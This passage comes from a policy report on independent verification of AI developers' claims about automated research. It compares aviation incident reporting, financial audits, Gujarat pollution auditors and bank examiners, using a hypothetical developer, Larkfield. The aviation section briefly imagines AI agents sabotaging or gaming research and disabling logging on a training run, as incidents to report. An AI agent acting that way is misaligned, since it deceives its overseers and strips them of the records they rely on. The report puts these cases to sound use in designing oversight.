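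The suit isn't about pooled data, and a developer can give figures to an intermediary without agreeing to slow down. But sharing data and agreeing to slow down could become hard to separate. Quarterly compute figures would help members of a cartel check whether the others are cheating, and a government would need much the same figures to verify a slowdown meant for safety. The intermediary should therefore avoid giving developers one another's figures, and should have no part in deciding how fast anyone works.

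Amodei had suggested that the government mediate, or at least enable, talks between the companies. AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By calling the request "moat-digging", the administration implied that the leading companies want to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions.

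The suspicion is fair, since a slowdown among today's leaders could protect their position whatever their motives. But the companies may not need an exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes for joint safety work. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for a data pool. A new safety zone could set conditions that an industry of five unequal companies can meet, such as wide ranges instead of exact totals.

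### Candid reports, and who answers for them

NASA's model would suit incidents in which an AI system sabotages or games the research it is doing. Engineers may be reluctant to report these incidents to their managers if they caused them through carelessness, such as by giving an agent too many permissions. If staff could report directly to an intermediary, an engineer could also mention a cluster that the company had left off its list, which would help with the completeness problem.

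Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. A near miss at a busy airport could involve any of thousands of pilots, but a report that an agent had disabled the logging on a 50,000-chip training run might identify the company and even the team. The intermediary could hold such reports back until it had similar ones from several companies, though this would delay urgent warnings. Pilots fear losing their licences, but an AI engineer is more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so any immunity would have to bind employers.

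Airlines also have a stronger reason to share data than AI developers do, because a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them. A developer that has found a way to speed up its research gains little by revealing how much. A voluntary pool might well attract good data on accidents and near misses, but developers would probably report compute figures only if the law required it.

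Protecting the reports encourages candour, but it also means they can't be used to hold anyone to account. If Larkfield's staff described fifty cases of sabotage by its agents, the intermediary could warn the whole industry, but it couldn't give the reports to a regulator as proof of Larkfield's negligence. This arrangement is reasonable only if someone else can investigate, as bank examiners can with their enforcement powers. The FAA's rule, like the 1962 census law, allows for such investigations by protecting the report but not the underlying records.

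## Financial auditors

Airlines volunteer most of the data they pool, but publicly traded companies must let an outside accounting firm check their figures every year. The company is the data holder, the accounting firm is the intermediary, and the relying public is mainly investors and lenders. Most large companies use one of the "Big Four" firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

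### What an auditor sees and reports

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the auditor checks them. The auditor can read the ledgers, contracts, payroll and board minutes, and can question any employee. A large company records millions of transactions, so the auditor tests samples, concentrating on items where an error would be large or easy to hide.

Auditors look for errors that are *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably care about them. A common starting point for the threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $10 million for a company that earned $200 million before tax. Smaller errors can still be material if, for example, they turn a loss into a profit or conceal a bribe.

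After months of work, the auditor publishes a short opinion in standard wording. In a clean opinion, the auditor confirms that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under the accounting rules. In a qualified opinion, it makes an exception for a particular item, and in an adverse opinion, it rejects the accounts. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence, it issues a disclaimer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, generally won't accept accounts with a disclaimer, so a listed company that withholds important records from its auditor will soon be in trouble with the regulator.

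Standard wording also mostly removes the need for a right to redact, because a clean opinion contains hardly any secrets. But readers can't tell from it whether a company passed comfortably or narrowly. Since 2019, auditors of large American companies have also had to describe the hardest judgements they made.

### Asking the bank

To check a company's claims about how much money it has, auditors write to its banks to ask about balances and loans, and to its customers to ask what they owe. The replies must go straight to the auditor, because a company that handles the letters can forge them.

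Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts in Asia. For several years its auditor, EY, relied on documents from the company and a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines, where the money had supposedly moved, disowned the documents about it, and Wirecard collapsed within days.

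Confirmation can also help with the completeness problem, but only if the auditor starts with something an outsider produced and looks for it in the ledger. A supplier's statement, for example, can reveal a debt that the company left out. Working the other way, from the ledger to a delivery note, checks only that a recorded sale is real.

An AI intermediary could do the same with at least four kinds of outside record.

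| Outside record | Who could confirm it | What it could reveal | Innocent reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | Cloud providers | A rented cluster missing from the developer's list | Deposits, discounts, free credits |
| Chip deliveries | Chip and server makers | Undeclared servers | Chips in storage or awaiting installation |
| Power bills | Utilities, data centre landlords | Chips working while the log calls them idle | Cooling, other tenants |
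| Payroll | Payroll processors, tax authorities | Researchers missing from the headcount | Contractors, staff with several roles |

Suppose Larkfield declares that its experiments used 200 million chip-hours last quarter. Its agents used 120 million of them, and 40 million of the total were on rented chips. The intermediary starts with what Larkfield paid its cloud providers and works out how many chip-hours it must have rented.

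| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Payments to cloud providers during the quarter | 130 |
| Minus payments for the previous quarter's use | −18 |
| Minus a deposit for next year | −4 |
| Plus this quarter's unpaid bills | +16 |
| Cost of this quarter's use | 124 |
| Minus storage, networking and ordinary servers | −20 |
| Rent for AI chips | 104 |

At $2 per chip-hour, $104 million pays for 52 million chip-hours, 12 million more than Larkfield declared. Larkfield shows that it reserved 2 million of the extra hours but never used them. The intermediary then asks the cloud providers to list every account held by Larkfield or its subsidiaries, and one provider reports an account that Larkfield hadn't mentioned. That account used the other 10 million hours.

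Whether the omission is material depends on the claim. If Larkfield had claimed only that agents used more than half of the hours, the claim would still be true, because even if people had used all 10 million missing hours, the agents' share would be 120 ÷ 210, or 57%. The share would fall below half only if people's experiments had used more than 40 million missing hours. But if Larkfield had declared 90 million agent hours out of 200 million, or 45%, 20 million hidden agent hours would be enough to raise the share to half (110 ÷ 220). The intermediary should therefore work out how large a gap it can tolerate for each claim. It should also ask why Larkfield left out the account, since a deliberate omission of any size is a bad sign.

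This method is fairly cheap because a developer's financial auditor already checks its largest bills. However, it depends on outside companies keeping reliable records, and a cloud provider with a stake in a developer has some reason to protect it. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, while also selling them computing. A provider might instead supply computing in exchange for shares, so that no ordinary invoice exists. The intermediary would therefore need to read the investment contracts too.

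### When the auditor has to talk

The professional code of American accountants forbids them to disclose a client's confidential information without consent, except in response to subpoenas and for reviews of the accountant's work. An accountant who breaks this rule can lose their licence, but doesn't face the prison term that a census researcher would.

In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to protect auditors' papers in the way that courts protect lawyers' notes. The tax authority was investigating the oil company Amerada Hess and demanded the papers in which its auditor had estimated how much extra tax the company might owe. Those papers in effect showed the weakest points in the company's tax return. An appeals court had protected them, but the Supreme Court reasoned that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser, whereas an auditor is a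 "public watchdog" who owes loyalty to investors.

The company's side argued that clients would be less candid if the tax authority could read the auditor's files. The Court answered that a company that hid things from its auditor would risk losing its clean opinion. That is a good answer where the law requires an audit, but it is less convincing for a voluntary AI audit, because a developer that fears lawsuits can decline to have one. A statute could protect the evaluator's notes as the census law protects companies' returns.

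Auditors must also escalate signs of illegal acts. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires an auditor who finds such signs to tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act is material and senior managers don't deal with it, the auditor may have to report to the full board. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to give its report to the SEC, even if it resigns. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the report's contents.

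A similar duty would suit AI evaluators because it gives the company a very brief chance to correct a misunderstanding. A statute for AI would have to define which events trigger the duty, since "illegal act" wouldn't cover most dangerous behaviour by an AI system.

### Enron and who pays

The weakness of this system is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped Carl Bass, one of its own accounting experts, from advising on the account. Bass had objected to some of Enron's methods. Iran used its right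 to reject nuclear inspectors similarly.

That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years. It filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, which ended its auditing of listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then hardly anything was left of the firm.

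Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's revenue of about $9.3 billion a year, but it was a huge client for the Houston office and for the partner in charge of its audit. This weakens the argument, often made, that a big intermediary won't risk its reputation for one client. An AI evaluator should therefore look at what its individual staff stand to gain from a developer, including future jobs, as well as how much of its income comes from that developer.

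Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The audit committee, made up of directors independent of management, now hires and oversees the auditor. The partner leading an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. An auditor can't sell its client most kinds of consulting, and a senior member of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top finance job with that client. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision that inspects and disciplines auditors.

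But the company still pays its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former SEC chairmen recommended making companies change audit firms periodically, and that Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and her colleagues also couldn't find any market in which the audited party didn't hire its auditor directly.

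### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors review part of the auditor's work and record a serious deficiency if the auditor didn't gather enough evidence for its opinion. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency.

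| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these rates don't describe the average audit. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte, which had deficiencies in three of 64 audits. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings aren't meant to assess an audit firm comprehensively. That is fair, but an auditor who checks too little may still miss serious errors in the accounts.

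The sudden improvement has attracted suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend would have put their rate at 14% to 17%. EY's rate went from 37% to 5% in two years. The board dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, though all four had the same date the year before. One possible explanation is that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. Outsiders can't check this because the law keeps that process secret.

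There is some evidence on each side. Audit regulators around the world have reported more problems since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. But smaller American firms with little political influence improved even more than the Big Four. The Big Four's rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Audit quality is unlikely to have fallen and recovered so much within five years, so the rate probably depends partly on how strict the inspectors are. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said that the board was still working out what had caused the improvement.

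The board itself has been under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff substantially, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Nearly all of those fines came before the board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July, as Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) shows.

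This year the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But the board has survived, and in November it approved a strategy up to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

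An overseer for AI evaluators would face the same pressure if one agency appointed its members and approved its budget. The PCAOB does have a good source of funding, a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers. The levy prevents audit firms from withholding the board's funds, but it can't protect the board from the SEC.

### How KPMG got the exam questions

KPMG had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections when it hired one of the board's inspectors, Brian Sweet, in 2015. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. Over the next two years, a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG leaked more plans. Senior KPMG staff used them to go back over the selected audits before the inspectors arrived. In early 2017, a KPMG partner learned of the leak and reported it, and the firm dismissed those involved. In 2019, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million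 for using the leaked plans and for cheating by its staff on internal training tests.

Intermediaries usually focus on protecting the data holder's secrets, but they also need to keep their inspection plans secret from the data holder. On the morning of a visit, an AI evaluator could randomly select which weeks of a job log to check, so that nobody could leak the selection beforehand. It could also require staff to wait before joining a company they had assessed.

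Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis now wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. This might let the board inspect more audits, and the firms know where their problems are. But it also gives the firms some influence over what inspectors look at. An evaluator who took a developer's advice this way should still choose some records at random.

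### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the audited company neither picks nor pays its auditor. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where heavily polluting plants have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year to measure the plants' air and water pollution. Plants in the study's comparison group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

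The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These were the back-checks.
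- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

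Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. This suggests that incentives were the problem, and that the reforms didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between readings). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the average, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The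 effect on honesty is therefore much better established than the effect on pollution.

The experiment shows that the reforms worked as a package but not how much each one contributed, because every plant in the reformed half got all of them. The sample was too small to test each reform separately. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began only in the second year. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants just as the bonus started, which suggests the bonus had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that back-checks helped by themselves.

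The paper also gives reasons to expect that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without back-checks, auditors might accept higher pay and report no more accurately. Without random assignment, even auditors subject to back-checks would want a reputation for leniency so that plants would keep hiring them. Anyone who copies only the central pool for AI auditing shouldn't expect to cut false reports by 80%.

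3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the regulator approved similar changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new rules included random assignment. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Borrowing the rules for AI

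Pooled payment looks like the most valuable reform to copy. Developers could pay a levy in proportion to their compute, and a public body could use it to hire evaluators. Random assignment is harder because AI has only a handful of leading developers and perhaps as few evaluators who could understand their systems, while Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. Some of those evaluators will have conflicts of interest, and learning a developer's systems takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need a lot of time to learn about the firm they audit. A three-year term that the developer couldn't cut short would preserve most of the benefit of random assignment.

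Back-checks should be easier in AI than in Gujarat, where the engineers had to take new readings because smoke disperses, and hope that the plant hadn't changed much in the meantime. If a job log is properly preserved, a second team could rerun a fifth of the evaluator's calculations on the same records.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying many of accountants' independence rules to AI auditors, along with graded levels of assurance. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and work on standard terms, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, in either direction. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper also calls for urgent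 work on other ways to pay auditors. These are sensible proposals, but a system that adopted only the oversight board and let developers choose and pay their auditors would have the same weakness that Sarbanes-Oxley left in place.

Developers could also set up internal audit departments that report to the board, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Internal auditors could see very sensitive material without sending it outside the company, and make sure the logs exist when an outside evaluator asks for them. But they are employees, so outsiders would still need someone else to check the results.

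Financial auditors' liability rules are harder to adopt for AI audits. If a company sells shares using false accounts, the buyers can sue its auditor without proving that it meant to deceive them, though the auditor can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably. Courts have been more reluctant to let everyone who reads the accounts sue over carelessness. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

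That warning applies strongly to AI, where the relying public might include every government in the world. The harm from a false figure about automation would be hard to price, and one lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit evaluator. Fines and loss of accreditation for careless work seem more practical than open-ended damages. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting auditors who follow established good practice. But AI auditing doesn't have much established practice yet, so a court would struggle to decide what a careful evaluator should have done.

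### No accounting standard for acceleration

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against a detailed set of rules. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes these rules, known as generally accepted accounting principles. They specify, for instance, when a company can count a sale as revenue. Nobody has written equivalent rules for AI R&D automation, and this is the biggest obstacle to auditing it like a set of accounts.

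At Larkfield, people launched 80% of experiments, while agents used 60% of the chip-hours. If the company also counted experiments that agents designed and people approved, the AI share might be 85%. An auditor could truthfully confirm any of these figures, but readers still couldn't compare Larkfield with a rival that had chosen a different measure.

The speed-up itself is even harder to audit, because it compares the actual pace of research with what the pace would have been without AI, which isn't recorded anywhere. Accountants do audit estimates of some things nobody can observe directly, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad. They test whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the bank applies its method consistently. But they can check those assumptions against decades of past defaults, and there is no comparable history for checking Kwa's estimate of the speed-up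 at Anthropic.

A precise standard also encourages people to design around it. Under the rules of the time, Enron could keep a partnership's debts off its books if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital, so it built partnerships that would just meet that threshold. One of them, Chewco, didn't qualify, because Enron's money backed part of the outsiders' stake under a side agreement. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron hadn't shown the auditors that agreement. If an AI standard counted who launched each experiment, Larkfield could have an employee click "launch" on everything its agents designed. The standard should depend on who really decided that the experiment was worth running, even though that takes more judgement to audit.

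Evaluators could start before a full standard exists by using agreed-upon procedures, a more modest service that accountants already offer. Accountants carry out specified checks and report the results without giving an overall opinion. An evaluator could report that it had compared Larkfield's job log with its cloud providers' records and found 10 million undeclared chip-hours. Readers could then draw their own conclusions about acceleration. Such a report is less satisfying than a clean opinion, but nobody can yet justify the assurance that a clean opinion would give.

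Writing any standard is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. American and international accounting bodies began a joint project on revenue in 2002 and published the resulting standard in 2014. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days, or about forty in the same period. An AI standard would probably need revising every year. Accountants keep figures comparable after a rule change by recalculating earlier years under the new rule, and an AI intermediary could do the same if developers had kept the raw logs. A rule requiring developers to keep those logs could take effect well before anyone agrees on how to measure acceleration.

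## Bank examiners

Bank examiners are government employees who check whether banks operate safely. At the largest American banks, teams of them work inside the bank all year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites them as a precedent for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems, records and staff. The comparison is fair in that both work on site, but examiners also have legal powers that no AI evaluator has. Even with those powers, they have missed some very large problems.

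### Powers, fees and findings

Three federal agencies do most bank examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the other state-chartered banks. Those who rely on these examinations include depositors, other banks, and the taxpayers who might have to pay for a rescue.

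A statute allows an OCC examiner to look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath, even without suspecting wrongdoing. A bank can also show an examiner its lawyers' advice without losing the right to keep that advice from people who sue it. An AI law would need a similar clause, because developers' lawyers would otherwise have good reason to withhold the most candid documents from evaluators.

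The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is funded by compulsory fees that depend mainly on a bank's size, so a bank can't reduce its fees in response to a finding it dislikes. But it can change regulators by changing its charter. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which already got 12–15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual. Washington Mutual failed the next year, and Congress later abolished the OTS. If AI developers paid a levy for evaluation, they shouldn't be able to choose who collects it.

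Resident examiners read the bank's internal reports, sit in on meetings and call in specialists for closer reviews. They give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. If they find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which is in practice an instruction to fix it. A bank that doesn't may face a private agreement, then a public order, and its regulator can also fine it or remove its managers.

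In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The restriction lasted more than seven years. A similar order might cap an AI developer's research compute until the developer fixed its monitoring.

Even with a right to see everything, examiners can miss what a bank doesn't show them, which is the completeness problem again. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase had about 110 resident examiners, but none sat with the London traders who lost the bank $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the traders' portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC, and that the OCC hadn't insisted on detailed data.

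### Secrets that belong to the regulator

A bank's rating, its examination reports and its correspondence with examiners are *confidential supervisory information*. Under the current rules, which the OCC (2026) has proposed to change, this information belongs to the agency, and a bank generally needs permission to disclose it. A bank therefore can't advertise that it has the best rating or publish its examination report to answer a false rumour.

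Banks may not publish their own examination results. Anthropic, by contrast, could redact METR's report and was free to discuss the assessment. Part of the banking rule would be worth adopting for AI audits because it would stop developers from quoting only the favorable parts of an evaluation. The evaluator would then need the power to publish a fair summary.

Examiners who reveal borrowers' names can go to prison for up to a year. For other leaks, prosecutors have relied on a general law against stealing government property. The OCC wants to delete the reference to that law from its rule, arguing that the threat of prosecution discourages banks from sharing information lawfully and that recent court decisions cast doubt on when the law applies. It would still refer a leak to prosecutors in extraordinary circumstances. Bank examiners face a much weaker deterrent than census researchers do.

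Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes how both agencies would let banks share more of this information without asking first. For example, a bank could show examination findings to a possible merger partner that signed a confidentiality agreement. The OCC would limit this to two potential partners per deal. Its proposal would also let a trade association collect findings from several banks, for up to three months, to produce anonymous totals. The public could request the documents after 25 years.

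The OCC would also let a bank disclose its own copy of an ordinary business plan, while the copy in the agency's files would stay confidential. In 1962, by contrast, Congress protected the copies of census forms that companies kept.

### How examiners come to defer

Examiners who spend years inside a bank may start to adopt the bank's point of view, a problem called *capture*. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many Wall Street firms, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim's report found that examiners deferred too much to banks, which made them less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. One interviewee had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. Staff also wanted consensus so much that warnings grew weaker as they were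 passed up to senior staff.

Two years later, the New York Fed hired a lawyer, Carmen Segarra, to examine the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to Segarra, her superiors pressed her to change the finding, and the New York Fed fired her in May 2012 after she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014.

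In one recording, a senior examiner calls a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". After the team questioned Goldman about it, a colleague suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions weren't criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals. The colleague worried about keeping Goldman's goodwill even though the bank had a legal duty to answer, and an AI evaluator whose access depends on a contract has far more reason to worry about a developer's goodwill.

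The recordings cover one team at one bank, and the New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra over her finding. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the whistleblower law she relied on didn't cover her complaint, so the court never decided whether she was right about Goldman.

Better statistical evidence comes from banks that state and federal examiners inspect in alternate turns, on a schedule set in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, compared the two groups' ratings of the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Since the schedule determined which examiners came, differences between banks can't explain the gap. The study found no sign that state examiners were seeking jobs at the banks, and attributed the gap partly to their greater concern for the local economy. Examiners can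 be lenient without being corrupt, so rules about their future jobs won't be enough to prevent leniency.

### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The count comes from the Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

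Examiners saw weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they issued their first formal finding about it only in November 2022. They planned to downgrade that part of its rating, but the bank failed first. A private agreement that would have required the bank to fix its risk management was in preparation from August 2022 until the failure. The review blamed a habit of gathering more evidence and seeking consensus before acting. The examiners had most of the relevant facts, so access was not the problem.

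Supervisors have since drawn different lessons about how readily examiners should criticise banks. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule, effective 2 November, that sets a common standard for matters requiring attention and defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for many enforcement orders. Such a practice must depart from prudent standards and either be likely to cause material financial harm if it continues or have already caused harm, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). In April the agencies had also issued a final rule barring regulators from using "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will hurt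 a bank.

The head of the American Bankers Association said in a statement that the August rule would focus attention on material financial risks, according to Banking Dive. Critics warned that the rule would make it harder to act against banks taking excessive risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has since asked regulators to drop the higher bar for criticism because of the dangers AI poses to banks.

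The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports both sides. Examiners with fewer minor findings to write up might have pressed the bank about interest rates sooner. But many of the early warnings concerned weak management, and the bank could have argued in 2021 that this wasn't yet likely to cost it much money.

The higher bar would be a poor fit for AI evaluators. Nobody can say how likely a gap in the logging of agents' experiments is to cause serious harm, so a developer could dispute almost every finding. Evaluators should be able to record small problems, rank them, and publish how many remain open and for how long. If the published counts showed that Larkfield had 31 open findings, ten of them over a year old, readers would learn something important about its management but none of its secrets.

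### A leak to Goldman and a hack of the regulator

In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner, Rohit Bansal, joined Goldman Sachs and obtained confidential documents from a former colleague who still worked at the Fed. Some concerned a bank that Bansal had supervised and that Goldman was advising. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property and received probation. Goldman dismissed Bansal. It paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. The Federal Reserve also found that Goldman had used confidential supervisory information in presentations meant to win business.

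Senior examiners, like senior auditors, must wait a year before joining a bank they have overseen. This rule protects the examiner's judgement but doesn't stop a former examiner from asking old colleagues for confidential information. An AI intermediary should therefore look closely at which files its staff open after a former teammate joins a developer.

In the largest known leak, an outside intruder read the OCC's email. The OCC confirmed the breach, which had begun in May or June 2023, on 12 February 2025. In a letter, the OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that the intruder had got in through a service account with administrator privileges. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports that the intruder obtained more than 150,000 emails from over 100 accounts. Some contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

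*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. S&P Global also named Bank of America. These banks have no right to refuse an examination, but they could change how they provided information, and the regulator was in a weak position to complain.

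In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC agreed on a common approach to highly sensitive bank documents, such as network diagrams and the results of simulated attacks. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets banks identify documents they consider highly sensitive. After talking with the bank, examiners decide whether to read these on site or on the bank's own systems instead of taking copies. They can still obtain a document for their files if their superiors approve. The agencies also promise to notify banks affected by a material breach within 72 hours of identifying them.

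SIFMA, a financial industry trade group, wants to go further. Its *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) argues that results of simulated attacks shouldn't leave the bank at all. It reports that some banks already decline to provide certain files, and it says banks should normally show other material, including AI models and their validation records, only on systems they control.

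Reading on site is a sensible default for AI evaluators, because an intermediary can't leak what it doesn't hold. But the software SIFMA recommends records what examiners view, so a company can see what interests them and prepare its answers. KPMG had to obtain inspection plans from insiders to get this kind of information. Only the evaluators or a separate security officer should be able to read a developer's log of what evaluators open. Evaluators also need to preserve the evidence behind their findings somewhere the developer can't alter it.

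### Whom the secrecy protects

Secrecy is meant to encourage candour and reduce the risk of bank runs. The OCC argues that banks would be wary of sharing bad news if it might become public, and that examiners would soften their criticism for fear of the consequences. If the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank had been published in 2022, depositors might have withdrawn their money months earlier.

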